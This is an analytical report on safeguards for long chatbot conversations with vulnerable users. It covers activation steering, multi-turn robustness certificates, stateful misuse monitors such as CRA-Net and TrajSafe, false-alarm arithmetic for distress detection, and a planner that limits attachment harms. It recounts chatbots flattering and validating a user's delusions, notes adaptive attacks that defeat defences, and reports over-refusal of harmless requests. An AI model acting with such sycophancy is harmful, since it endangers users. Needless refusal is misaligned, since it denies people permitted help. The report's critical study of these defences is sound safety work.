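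In tests on four open models, BarrierSteer cut the rate of harmful replies to nine kinds of attack prompt from between 6% and 51% to between 0% and 1.3%. It was less reliable against an attack designed to adapt to defences, which still succeeded 53% of the time with Gemma 2, compared with 70% without it. A stronger correction helps but makes the model less useful. When Tran and colleagues raised *α* from 0.01 to 1 on a small Qwen model, it refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%.

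They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier matching what they mean by safety, and that it covers the model's activations but gives no worst-case guarantee for the text. When a user's state changes over a conversation, the labels are the weak point. If reviewers label a reply like ChatGPT's offer to Brooks as safe, the barrier learns to allow similar replies.

Because the activations reflect the whole context, researchers could in principle overcome this limitation without changing the mathematics, by training a barrier on labels that record how each conversation turned out. They would first have to find out how the users fared and which replies affected the outcome.

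### A certificate that covers several turns

One recent method covers several turns of a conversation rather than a single reply. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) define *k*-turn certified robustness as the probability that a conversation stays safe on all of its next *k* turns when the user sends whichever permitted messages make that least likely. Like Picano and Niyato's limit, this measure applies to several turns and counts a failure on any of them.

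The main restriction is the permitted set, which contains only messages within a few character edits of a reference message, with a maximum of five in the main tests. "I can cope" and "I can't cope" are two edits apart, so the set may include a message with the opposite meaning. "It's all too much for me" means much the same as "I can't cope" but is too many edits away to be included. A user whose beliefs change over several weeks will write new sentences that the certificate doesn't cover.

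If the chance of staying safe on each turn is at least *p*, the simplest lower bound on the chance of staying safe for *k* turns is *p*ᵏ. Liu and colleagues get a higher bound by grouping similar conversations and giving each group its own probability.

| Model | Turns | Reported certified bound | Share of trials that stayed safe under gradually escalating attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
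| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 13% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 20 | 2% | 22% |

A guarantee that 2% of conversations will stay safe for twenty turns is of little use. Liu and colleagues also define a second probability, *β*, as a minimum chance that the next state is safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. They say that *β*ᵏ improves on *p*ᵏ when *β* is larger than *p*, but by their own definitions *β* can't be larger than *p*, because the chance of being safe and keeping that distance can't exceed the chance of being safe.

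The formula that combines *β* with the clusters has a similar fault. It equals the bound from the clusters alone multiplied by a number no greater than one, so it can't be higher than that bound. Yet for Llama 2 at five turns, Liu and colleagues report 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for the clusters alone. They also estimated the probabilities from 100 samples per cluster. The figures are therefore better read as estimates than as proven limits.

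Liu and colleagues tested safety with a yes-or-no detector that looks for refusal phrases and unsafe keywords. When they replaced it with a neural classifier, the share of five-turn trials with Llama 2 that counted as safe under small character edits rose from 66% to 70%. Neither detector measures whether a user has become more isolated or more convinced of something false. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of both the detector and the permitted set. They suggest replacing character edits with a measure of meaning, which would require a corresponding method for certifying a single turn.

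### Four gaps

More accurate versions of these techniques would still have four gaps in common:

1. The horizon ends with the reply. Safe-completion training, single-message classifiers and BarrierSteer all judge one reply or message at a time, and InferenceGuard starts each reply with a fresh budget. The *k*-turn certificate looks further ahead, but only for messages close to those its designers expected.
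2. The cost measures the text and not its effect on this person. "You can always talk to me" might comfort one user after a bad day and give another a reason not to ring a friend.
3. The reply changes the next message. A developer who tests a safeguard on a fixed set of messages can't discover that its replies lead users to write more worrying ones.
4. The relevant state is hidden. The system can read every word and every activation, but whether the user has slept, or still sees anyone, it can only infer from what they type.

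### Carrying the budget from turn to turn

The budget tracker seems the easiest of these techniques to extend. An operator could give the whole conversation one budget and let every reply draw on it. Ji and colleagues don't propose this, so the analysis below is this report's own and uses invented costs.

After reply *n*, the remaining budget is *B*ₙ₊₁ = *B*ₙ − *c*ₙ, where *B*ₙ is the budget before the reply and *c*ₙ is the reply's safety cost. If no reply's cost exceeds the remaining budget, the total cost over the conversation can't exceed the starting budget. This limit covers the whole conversation rather than a single reply, but the operator has to decide how large the starting budget should be.

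Suppose the cost model assigns ordinary replies an average cost of 0.05 because of false alarms. A budget of 10 would then last for 200 replies. Costs are never negative, so good replies can't restore the budget, and once it ran out the chatbot could send only replies with zero cost. The people who had talked to it longest would get the most restricted service, possibly in the middle of a crisis. A budget of 250 would cover Brooks's 5,000 exchanges, but a single terrible reply could use up 100 of it, so the operator would also need a limit on each reply.

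Adding 0.05 to the budget each turn would keep the chatbot from running out, but it would leave the total unlimited. Ji and colleagues' discount factor doesn't solve the problem either. If *γ* were 0.99 for each turn, a reply on turn 500 would count less than 1% as much as the same reply at the start. For someone sinking into a delusion, the later replies may well be more dangerous.

Even with a budget of the right size, the total includes only what the cost model penalizes. If calling an idea "incredibly insightful" carries no penalty, doing so 5,000 times adds nothing to the total, and the guarantee still holds as the user becomes delusional. The penalty would have to reflect the effect on the user.

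That effect depends on a state the system can't observe. Suppose that a reply presenting the chatbot as the user's closest confidant does one unit of harm to a dependent user and none to anyone else. In the earlier example, a user had a 24% chance of being dependent after one warning sign. If the system doesn't update that estimate and deducts the expected harm of 0.24 per reply, a budget of 10 will allow 41 such replies. A dependent user will by then have suffered 41 units of harm, about four times the limit. Deducting a full unit each time would protect that user, but it would use up everyone else's budget within ten replies. The almost-sure guarantee requires tracking the actual harm, and here the system has only an estimate.

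Once the cost includes what happens to the user, a guarantee with probability one also has to hold for every user reaction that has any chance of occurring. Some people in a suicidal crisis will die whatever a chatbot writes. If a death breaks the limit, every policy has some chance of breaking it with such a user, so every policy has an infinite expected cost and the theorem no longer applies. An operator could at most guarantee a small probability of harm, as in Picano and Niyato's limit, with its tolerance *δ*.

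Carrying the budget forward therefore extends the horizon but does not close the other three gaps. To close them, the system would need the belief and the transition probabilities of a POMDP. The running total could still be a useful input, because it records how much doubtful text the user has already received.

### What reply-level safeguards do well

Some replies are dangerous for almost anyone, such as practical help with self-harm. A system can block such a reply without knowing who the user is or how the conversation began, but it must do so before the user reads it. A good classifier that saw only each reply, and not the months of conversation before it, might have stopped most of the roughly seven replies in Moore and colleagues' chat logs that encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

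Preventing rare disasters also matters more as conversations get longer. If a filter stopped nine in ten dangerous replies, the 39% risk over 5,000 turns in the earlier example would fall to about 5%. Safe-completion training also appears to make the remaining failures milder. Yuan and colleagues examined unsafe replies to biology questions and found that 15% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

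Reply-level safeguards work from the first message, when a conversation-level monitor has no history to use. They can also add little delay. BarrierSteer's correction, when needed, added 2.4 milliseconds per token on the small Qwen model. In Picano and Niyato's simulation, even a filter that uses only the latest message does well. A system that plans several turns ahead would still need to check the wording of its replies, because it could sensibly decide to direct someone to a friend but phrase the suggestion cruelly.

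When a safeguard blocks a reply, the chatbot has to send something else. A crisis line number may be right for a user who has just mentioned suicide for the first time, but if a user has already called the line twice that night, it might be better to ask who else is in the house.

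## Estimating a user's risk from what the system can see

To choose the right reply, a system has to estimate the user's condition from records that the operator mostly keeps for other reasons.

| What the operator can record | What it might indicate | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | Hopelessness, or a fixed false belief | The user is writing a novel |
| Time and length of sessions | Lost sleep, or compulsive use | Night shifts |
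| Stored memories | An earlier crisis | An outdated or mistaken note |
| Account details, such as date of birth | A user under 18 | A false date, or a parent's account |

The system has no record of a diagnosis, a missed meal or a worried friend unless the user mentions it. It also can't see the user's conversations with another company's chatbot. Brooks consulted both ChatGPT and Gemini, so neither company had the full record. Picano and Niyato's model includes a profile of the user's susceptibility and recovery, which an operator would have to infer from how the user had reacted to earlier replies.

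### Finding cues in a message

Picano and Niyato reduce each message to four yes-or-no cues: whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social partner, discloses something that makes them vulnerable, and suggests that the chatbot is displacing other people. A message such as "I cancelled dinner with my sister because you understand me better" would probably contain at least two of these cues.

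Three small language models look for the cues. Picano and Niyato ran them on the 1,500 generated messages and estimated how often each cue appears at each stage of the relationship. The system uses these rates in Bayes' rule to update its belief. It treats cues as independent once the stage is known, so if two cues appear in 80% and 70% of messages at some stage, it assumes that both appear in 56%. This assumption is doubtful because a single sentence can trigger several cues, and it makes the system too confident. The three models give slightly different rates, so the system keeps a separate belief for each model and averages them.

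In simulation, the most likely stage according to this average was wrong on 44.1% of turns. Using the history helped considerably, since an estimate from the latest message alone was wrong on 65.5%, and random guessing among the five stages would be wrong on 80%. Some of the errors are small, because the error rate counts mistaking stage 3 for stage 2 the same as mistaking stage 4 for stage 0. However, the simulated users moved between stages by much the same rules that the system assumed, and real people won't, so the error rate may be higher in practice.

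The error rate also depends on how the chatbot replies. For a chatbot that always chose the most pleasing type of reply, the error rate with history was only 16.4%, because nearly all of its users reached stage 4, which made their stage easy to guess. A safer chatbot keeps more users in the middle stages, where their stage is harder to guess, so a low error rate doesn't mean that users are doing well.

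The better estimate also did not make simulated users safer in this setting. Of 600 users, 20 reached stage 4 under a filter with memory and 16 under a filter that used only the latest message, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Picano and Niyato also audited the cues on 177 real messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They found 117 by searching for phrases such as declarations of affection or questions about the chatbot's feelings, and picked the other 60 at random. They used language models to supply the reference labels and left out messages whose label was uncertain. Their paper gives no accuracy figures for this audit. High accuracy would mainly have shown that language models agree with one another about clear cases. People who only hint at loneliness would be rare in this sample, and nobody knows what stage any of the writers had reached.

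DelusionScore, described earlier, has had a more informative test. Shimgekar and colleagues convert each text into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning, and a simple statistical model turns these into a score. On posts held back from training, the model flagged 88% of those from the communities about unusual experiences, and 94% of the posts it flagged came from those communities. But when two people read 100 of the posts and judged whether the language was delusion-related, their judgements matched the source community only 80% of the time. Since the model identified the source community more reliably than human judgements of delusion did, it has probably learned some of the communities' vocabulary as well as signs of delusion.

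### Adding up weak signs

One cue is seldom enough to judge a user's risk, and *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a test of whether chatbots combine several. A scripted user asks for help with everyday tasks and mentions signs of trouble in passing. In the depression scenario, the signs are social withdrawal, trouble concentrating, poor eating, low motivation and poor sleep. One version of the script spreads these five cues over turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, another puts them all in turn 21, and a third leaves them out. If a chatbot shows concern when the cues come together but not when they come separately, it has failed to combine them. Every chatbot receives the same messages, so differences between their replies can't come from differences in what the user said.

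The chatbot's own replies also provide evidence. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for psychological risk factors in 6,237 replies from 705 conversations. A factor found in one reply tended to recur in the next. Different factors appeared together in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their overall rates would predict. According to the paper, a single detection is not enough evidence of harm, but repeated or simultaneous detections could be used to monitor a conversation over time.

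This clustering gives an operator a reason to look at whole conversations, but simply counting detections would mislead, just as counting cues does with an effusive user. Ten detections in a row may come from one bad stretch of conversation, or from one habit of phrasing that the detector misclassifies every time.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a monitor for conversations that become unsafe although each turn looks acceptable. They built it mainly to detect misuse, such as a forbidden request that someone spreads over several messages. A conversation shows what they call Conversational Risk Accumulation if it meets three conditions:

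1. The conversation as a whole violates a policy.
2. The risk score of every turn, judged alone, stays below a threshold *τ*.
3. Some score that uses the history reaches a threshold *θ*.

As written, the third condition excludes nothing, because a function that gave every conversation the maximum score would satisfy it. To be useful, the condition must also require the score to stay below *θ* for harmless conversations. The second condition makes the category depend on the filter in use. Brooks's conversation harmed him gradually, but it might not qualify, because OpenAI's classifiers marked most of the sampled replies to him as showing unwavering agreement.

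The monitor computes three signals at each turn. *S*₁, drift, measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject. *S*₂, accumulated information, measures how much the chatbot has revealed about particular people, organisations and places, with more weight for sensitive details. *S*₃ rises when the chatbot's refusals and hedges have become rarer over the last six turns. After scaling the signals to a range from 0 to 1, Mishra and colleagues combine them:

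risk = 0.35 *S*₁ + 0.45 *S*₂ + 0.20 *S*₃

They evaluate this score with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 240 artificial conversations of equal length, half harmful and half harmless versions on similar topics, the weighted sum reached only 0.598. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful conversations also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

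Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the evidence. At each turn, the network takes eight numbers as input, including the three signals, the length of the reply and the score from any existing filter, and updates a running summary of the conversation. Its AUROC on the same test was 0.993. When they rebuilt the conversations from reworded templates and retrained the network, the AUROC fell to 0.829, so part of the first result came from recognising stock phrases.

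### Whether the scorer detects risk

A monitor can score well on a test set for reasons unrelated to risk. Mishra and colleagues used a version of an older collection that draws on dialogues introduced in *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024). In that version, every conversation labeled harmful had three user messages and every one labeled harmless had one, so a program that only counted messages would score a perfect 1.0. Mishra and colleagues noticed this flaw and built a new set in which every conversation has three user messages. It combines 750 harmful conversations from the older collection with 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared.

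| Method | AUROC on the new set |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3, an existing moderation model | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard, an existing moderation model | 0.997 |

Mishra and colleagues present CRA-Net's score of 0.919 as evidence that the model, which was trained only on artificial conversations, also works on conversations written by people. It is doubtful that the harmful examples fit that description, because Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues, which they edited by hand when GPT-4's safety rules got in the way. The harmless examples were real chats, from which Mishra and colleagues had removed any containing unsafe keywords. The harmful and harmless examples therefore differ in authorship and subject as well as in risk.

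The weighted sum shows how much such differences could matter. Its AUROC of 0.063 means that it ranked harmless conversations above harmful ones about 94% of the time. Reversing the score, so that it flagged the conversations with the least accumulated risk, would give an AUROC of 0.937, which is better than the trained CRA-Net. On a similar test, Mishra and colleagues explain that ordinary users change the subject more. CRA-Net may have learned more than this, but this test can't show it because the reversed score does so well.

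Qwen3Guard's near-perfect result has the same weakness. It also conflicts with the paper's report that Qwen3Guard flags every harmless conversation when it catches 90% of the harmful ones. If that were true, the other 10% would score below every harmless conversation, and its AUROC could be at most 0.90. Even so, these results don't suggest that an operator would gain accuracy by replacing a good moderator that reads the whole transcript with CRA-Net. CRA-Net's advantages are practical. It gives a score after each turn, runs in under a millisecond once the signals are ready, and lets an operator see which signal rose.

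A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. At the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the harmful conversations in the new set and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. In another test, a threshold chosen the same way flagged 80% of 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats. An operator would have to choose the threshold again using its own users' conversations.

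### From misuse to distress

CRA-Net would also need new training before it could detect distress. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types of misuse and tested it on a fifth, the average AUROC was 0.628, and it did worse than chance on two of the five types. Conversations with a user who is slowly losing touch with friends differ from all five types far more than those types differ from one another.

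Of the three signals, the decline in hedging is the most relevant to vulnerable users, because a chatbot that gradually stops disagreeing is becoming sycophantic. But the signal measures change, and there may have been little to detect in Brooks's case, since ChatGPT reassured him every time he asked for a reality check. The current version of the signal also relies on a list of refusal phrases, and it agreed with Llama Guard's labels on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

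Drift would rise as a conversation moved from pi to encryption to signals from space, but also when someone finished their homework and asked for a recipe. It might stay low while a user spent a month in despair about one subject. The information signal counts what the chatbot reveals, whereas to detect distress an operator would need to track what the user reveals, such as when they last mentioned seeing a friend.

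TrajSafe, another monitor for misuse, can respond to uncertainty by asking a question. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a small language model to read the conversation before each reply. It can let the chatbot answer normally or add a private instruction to ask what the user intends, limit the answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. Training rewarded it equally for safe outcomes and for restraint:

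*R* = 0.5 (1 − *h*) + 0.5 *s*

Here *h* is a harmfulness score for the whole conversation. For a harmless user, the restraint score *s* is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and less than 0.3 if it does. For a malicious user, *s* is 0 if the monitor never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice, then falls with each further intervention.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the chatbot, 86% of the simulated malicious conversations produced harmful replies. The best existing moderator reduced this to 30%, but the chatbot then needlessly refused in 55% of the harmless conversations. With TrajSafe, the figures were 10% and 12%. The existing moderators were given the same conversation history, so that alone can't explain the improvement. But they could only trigger a fixed warning to the chatbot, while TrajSafe could write a specific instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether TrajSafe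 was better at detecting risk or at responding to it.

Asking a distressed user a question can reveal a good deal about their hidden state. Suppose the chatbot asks the earlier user, who had a 24% chance of being dependent after one cue, whether they have seen anyone this week. If 70% of dependent users and 20% of others would say no, a no raises the probability to about 53% and a yes lowers it to 11%. The estimate depends on honest answers. Someone planning misuse has a reason to lie, and a distressed person may play things down, as Brooks did with his brother.

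TrajSafe's limits on intervention don't suit vulnerable users. It treats any intervention with a harmless user as a mistake, but asking a tired student how they are sleeping does little harm. It also discourages more than two interventions, and someone in a long crisis may need many. An operator could keep TrajSafe's range of responses but would have to write a new reward. The operator would also have to test it with people in distress, because Guo and colleagues used only simulated users in single sessions.

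### Why most flags would be wrong

Few users of a general-purpose chatbot are in serious distress, which limits what any monitor can achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often possible signs of such distress appear.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
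| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap. In the first row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and a monitor flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly doesn't flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk, and the monitor flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct. Applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same monitor would wrongly flag about eight million people a week and miss 120,000 who were at risk.

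If 0.07% of users were at risk, as in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, about 6% of flags would be correct. DelusionScore would do worse if it scored single messages from the general public. Its test results imply that it would wrongly flag roughly 6% of ordinary posts, so if one message in 10,000 came from someone with psychosis or mania, about one flag in 640 would be correct.

For half of the flags to be correct at 0.15% prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.135%, or one person in 740. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. One version of CRA-Net had no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary chats, but its threshold was chosen using those same chats. Even if it had no false alarms on 1,000 new chats, the true rate could still be 0.3%, and fewer than a third of flags would then be correct.

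If a second check on the flagged users had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and its errors were independent, it would raise the share of correct flags from 12% to 92%. But a novelist who writes about suicide might be wrongly flagged by both checks for the same reason. Asking the user directly is a more promising second check because it adds new information.

Repeated monitoring also produces more false alarms. If 1% of harmless users were flagged at random each week, about 41% would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would often be flagged repeatedly, so fewer users would be affected but each would bear more of the burden. How much this matters depends on the response, since a police visit would burden a wrongly flagged user more than a gentle question would.

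The same arithmetic also casts doubt on the prevalence figures. If nobody were at risk, a detector with a specificity of 99.85% would still flag 0.15% of users. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. The estimates also depend on what people type, so they leave out anyone who is in danger but doesn't mention it.

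### Age and earlier sessions

An operator might also try to predict whether a user is under 18, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. Mentions of homework or a school timetable could be evidence that they are, although a teacher might mention both. Age is easier to estimate than distress because it changes slowly, so evidence from many sessions remains useful, and because an identity document can confirm it.

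Errors would still be common. Suppose that 5% of users are under 18, and a predictor catches 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults. About half of the people it treats as minors would be adults. They might get more cautious replies than they wanted or have to prove their age, while a minor misclassified as an adult would lose protection. An operator that cares more about missing minors will accept misclassifying more adults. Age is also a crude guide to vulnerability, since Brooks was 47 and the medical professional who developed psychosis was 26.

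Estimating distress across sessions is harder because the user's condition can change while they are away. In the earlier example, two cues raised the probability of dependence to 65%. Suppose that, between visits, 10% of dependent users recover each week and 1% of others become dependent. After eight weeks without a message, the probability would fall to about 31%. A system that kept the old figure would treat many recovered people as dependent, while resetting to 5% would discard useful evidence. Silence is ambiguous, since the user might have recovered, gone into hospital or moved to another chatbot.

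Mishra and colleagues measure drift from the start of each session, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover risks that persist across sessions. Someone who opened a new chat every night would therefore start with no history of earlier risk. An operator could store the estimate between sessions, but a stored label can also do harm. A chatbot given a note that the user may be paranoid might later dismiss their true report that a former partner is following them.

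### Privacy

A monitor that estimates distress creates a record about a person's mental health, even if they never agreed to an assessment. Even if the record is wrong, it could embarrass them in a data breach or count against them in a custody dispute. Mishra and colleagues note that harmless details can become sensitive in combination, which is why their monitor tracks what a chatbot reveals. Details in a distress monitor's records can combine in the same way. A remark about poor sleep, a change of medication and a cancelled dinner may each mean little, but together they can suggest a diagnosis.

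Monitoring can also make the evidence less reliable. Some people confide in a chatbot because they expect no consequences. If they learn that certain words trigger a review, they may stop using those words or move to a service with no safeguards. The monitor would then detect less distress even though users were no less distressed.

An operator can reduce the intrusion by keeping a score instead of the text, deleting it after a fixed period, and letting users see and correct it. Running a small monitor on its own computers also avoids sending conversations to another company, a drawback Mishra and colleagues see in using a commercial language model as the judge. But a score without the text is hard for a reviewer to check, and early deletion removes the history that made the estimate better. People who want help may accept the intrusion, but an operator can't assume that everyone else does.

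### Languages and cultures

Most of the tools described here were trained on English text. Mishra and colleagues use an English-language program to find names, and DelusionScore was trained on text from English-language Reddit communities. A list of English refusal phrases will miss a polite refusal in Japanese.

Translation doesn't remove cultural differences in how people describe distress. Someone who says their dead mother spoke to them last night may be describing a religious practice, a common experience of grief or a symptom. Another person might express despair mainly by describing headaches and tiredness. A monitor trained on how one community describes distress could raise too many alarms about the first person and miss the second.

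Average figures can hide these errors. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of users who write in its main language and 5% of users who write in another, and the second group makes up one-twentieth of users. The overall false-alarm rate is 1.2%, close to the main group's 1%, but about a fifth of all false alarms fall on the second group.

OpenAI consulted nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them contributed to its work on sensitive conversations. These clinicians can help write better definitions of distress, but the company's post gives no error rates by language. Measuring those rates would take a lot of data. If 0.15% of users are at risk, there would be only about 15 cases a week among 10,000 users of a language, and someone who understands the language and its idioms would have to confirm each one.

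## Choosing a reply by its later effects

Once a system has estimated how attached a user is, it has to choose a reply. A filter picks the most useful reply that is unlikely to lead to harm before the next message. Picano and Niyato built a planner that also considers which replies would still be safe several turns later. They tested it on the five-stage model of attachment described earlier, in which only stage 4, the displacement of human relationships, counts as harm.

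### How the planner works

The planner chooses one of five types of reply, and a language model then writes the text. Each type has a usefulness score and a "pressure", which is positive if the reply tends to move users towards higher stages and negative if it tends to move them back.

| Type of reply | Pressure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | +2 | 1.00 |
| Validate what the user says | +1 | 0.80 |
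| Stay on the task | 0 | 0.60 |
| Challenge the user's claims | −1 | 0.45 |
| Redirect the user to other people | −2 | 0.25 |

A protective reply can also be the most useful one, but these scores are based on the assumption that protection always reduces usefulness. Brooks, who kept asking for a reality check, would have found a challenge the most useful of the five replies.

At each turn, the planner goes through four steps:

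1. It considers plans, each of which assigns a type of reply to every one of the next few turns. There are 25 possible plans for two turns and 78,125 for seven.
2. It calculates each plan's risk over eight turns, assuming that the system redirects the user on every turn after the plan ends. It does this under three candidate models of the user, which differ in how readily the user changes stage and which cues they show, and takes the worst result.
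3. It rejects any plan whose risk exceeds the tolerance, *δ*. A type of reply is admissible if at least one of the remaining plans begins with it.
4. It gives each remaining plan a weight, adds up the weights of the plans that begin with each type, and picks the type with the largest total.

The weight of a plan is

Pr(no harm) × exp(*β* × total usefulness)

The probability comes from the main candidate model, and *β* sets how heavily usefulness counts. Picano and Niyato set *β* to 1, so one more point of usefulness multiplies a plan's weight by about 2.7. The system sends only the first reply of a plan. After the user's next message, it updates its belief and plans again.

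To check whether a reply leaves a safe way forward, the planner only has to test the plan that uses the most protective type of reply on every remaining turn. If even that plan is too risky, the planner rules the reply out.

### A two-turn example

Suppose a user is at stage 2 and the system has only two types of reply, companionable (usefulness 1.00) and redirecting (0.25). A companionable reply has a 20% chance of moving the user up one stage in the main candidate model and a 25% chance in a second model, in which the user is more susceptible. A redirecting reply never moves the user up. The planner looks two turns ahead with a tolerance of 5%.

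| Plan | Risk, main model | Risk, susceptible model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionable, then companionable | 4% | 6.25% | Rejected |
| Companionable, then redirecting | 0% | 0% | 3.49 |
| Redirecting, then companionable | 0% | 0% | 3.49 |
| Redirecting, then redirecting | 0% | 0% | 1.65 |

A filter that looked only one turn ahead would send the companionable reply, which is more useful and can't take the user from stage 2 to stage 4 in one step. But that reply leaves only one safe plan, with a weight of 3.49. Redirecting leaves two, with a total weight of 5.14, so the planner redirects. Without the susceptible model, the first plan would also remain, with a weight of 7.09, and the planner would choose the companionable reply, whose total would be 10.58.

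The total also depends on how the designer divides replies into types. Suppose the designer splits redirecting into two types, suggesting a friend and suggesting a doctor, each with the same effects and usefulness as the original. The companionable reply now begins two safe plans, with a total of 6.98, while each redirecting type totals 6.79. The planner switches to the companionable reply, although nothing about the user has changed. Picano and Niyato's redirecting type combines suggestions of other people, referrals to professional help and statements of the chatbot's limits, so dividing it further might have led to different choices.

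### A learned shortcut

The number of plans grows quickly with their length, so Picano and Niyato trained a generative flow network to estimate the totals. This kind of neural network builds a plan one reply at a time. Training adjusts it until it produces each plan with a probability proportional to that plan's weight. In the original two-turn example, it would start by redirecting about 60% of the time, because plans that start that way hold about 60% of the total weight. The planner therefore only has to choose the first reply that the network gives the highest probability.

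The network learns from sampled plans before any conversation starts. Because the safety check runs separately, an error in the network can lead to a poorer choice among admissible replies but can't make an inadmissible one acceptable. The network agreed with the exact calculation in 91% to 100% of the test situations. The exact calculation was still possible for seven-turn plans, so the network matters more for longer plans or more types of reply. For example, ten types of reply over eight turns would give 100 million plans.

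*Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) describes another way to look ahead. The method generates several complete replies, has a simulated user and the chatbot continue the conversation from each, and scores the resulting branches. Comparing complete replies takes account of wording, which choosing among five types of reply does not. The scores depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. The method uses them to prepare training data, whereas Picano and Niyato's planner chooses replies during the conversation.

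### When protective replies work well

Picano and Niyato simulated 600 conversations of 30 turns for each method, with equal numbers of users at low, medium and high susceptibility. A chatbot that always chose the most pleasing type of reply harmed 99.8% of users. One that reinforced or validated 70% of the time, to imitate deployed chatbots, harmed 67.7%.

With two-turn plans and a 5% tolerance, the planner protected users no better than the filter that read only the latest message. The planner harmed 16 users (2.67%), and the filter also harmed 16. Their average usefulness was almost the same, at 0.670 for the planner and 0.665 for the filter. The planner did redirect users less often, on 18% of turns compared with 28%, which may matter to users tired of being told to call a friend. When Picano and Niyato reweighted the results so that only a tenth of users were highly susceptible, the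 planner harmed 2.90% of users and the filter 2.50%.

Planning seven turns ahead reduced harm to 0.17%, or one user, and usefulness fell to 0.624. A stricter filter could have achieved most of that reduction. The filter with memory, which doesn't plan, harmed three users at a usefulness of 0.619. Its threshold apparently varied between comparisons to keep its usefulness close to the planner's.

### When protective replies are weaker

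In a second setting, Picano and Niyato halved the pressure value for redirecting from −2 to −1, so that redirecting worked no better than challenging the user's claims. The table compares the planner with the filter that has memory.

| Setting | Turns planned | Tolerance | Harm, planner | Harm, filter | Usefulness, planner | Usefulness, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2 | 5% | 2.67% | 3.33% | 0.670 | 0.675 |
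| Main | 7 | 5% | 0.17% | 0.50% | 0.624 | 0.619 |
| Main | 7 | 20% | 2.83% | 13.83% | 0.684 | 0.691 |
| Weaker replies | 2 | 5% | 2.67% | 17.83% | 0.625 | 0.629 |
| Weaker replies | 7 | 5% | 0.17% | 9.00% | 0.619 | 0.616 |
| Weaker replies | 7 | 20% | 2.17% | 64.00% | 0.672 | 0.682 |

The differences in the last four rows are statistically significant. The filter allows warm replies until the next turn looks dangerous, by which time the user is probably at stage 3. Redirecting can still bring the user back if it works well, but otherwise they stay at stage 3 for longer, and a small risk on each turn adds up over 30 turns. The planner keeps more users at lower stages. Some of its advantage may come from stepping in earlier, which a filter could also do if it were designed to avoid stage 3.

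How the planner ranks replies also matters. A simpler rule applied the same safety check and then sent the most useful reply that passed. With weaker protective replies and a 5% tolerance, it harmed 7.83% of users, and its average usefulness was only 0.592. Its early warm replies brought users closer to harm, so it probably had to send more of the least useful replies later.

### What the guarantee covers

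The safety check establishes that after each admissible reply, at least one continuation keeps the risk within the tolerance for eight turns. But the planner doesn't have to follow that continuation. It plans again after the next message and may postpone the protective replies that made its last choice acceptable. Harm can then exceed the tolerance. In the main setting, the simpler rule harmed 6.33% of users at a tolerance of 5%, and 31.67% at a tolerance of 20%. The conversations also lasted almost four times as long as the eight turns the check covers. On some turns no reply was admissible (5.1% of turns for the planner with two-turn plans), so the check provided no guarantee.

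The guarantee also doesn't explain why longer plans were safer. When the planner checks a first reply, it assumes that all later replies will be the most protective ones, so the same first replies are admissible in two-turn and seven-turn plans. This is why the simpler rule harmed the same share of users at both lengths. The improvement from 2.67% to 0.17% must therefore come from the ranking, which has no guarantee. In a two-turn plan, six redirecting replies always follow, so a risky start looks easy to undo. Many seven-turn plans contain several more warm replies, so a risky start makes more of those plans inadmissible.

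The calculation is valid for a real person only if the candidate models describe that person. The models stay within 25% of the user's assumed profile, and the three profiles multiply the chance of moving up a stage by 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6. If the system assumes a highly susceptible user has medium susceptibility, the highest multiplier among its candidates is 1.375, which is below the user's 1.6. Such mistakes are likely because an operator can only infer the profile.

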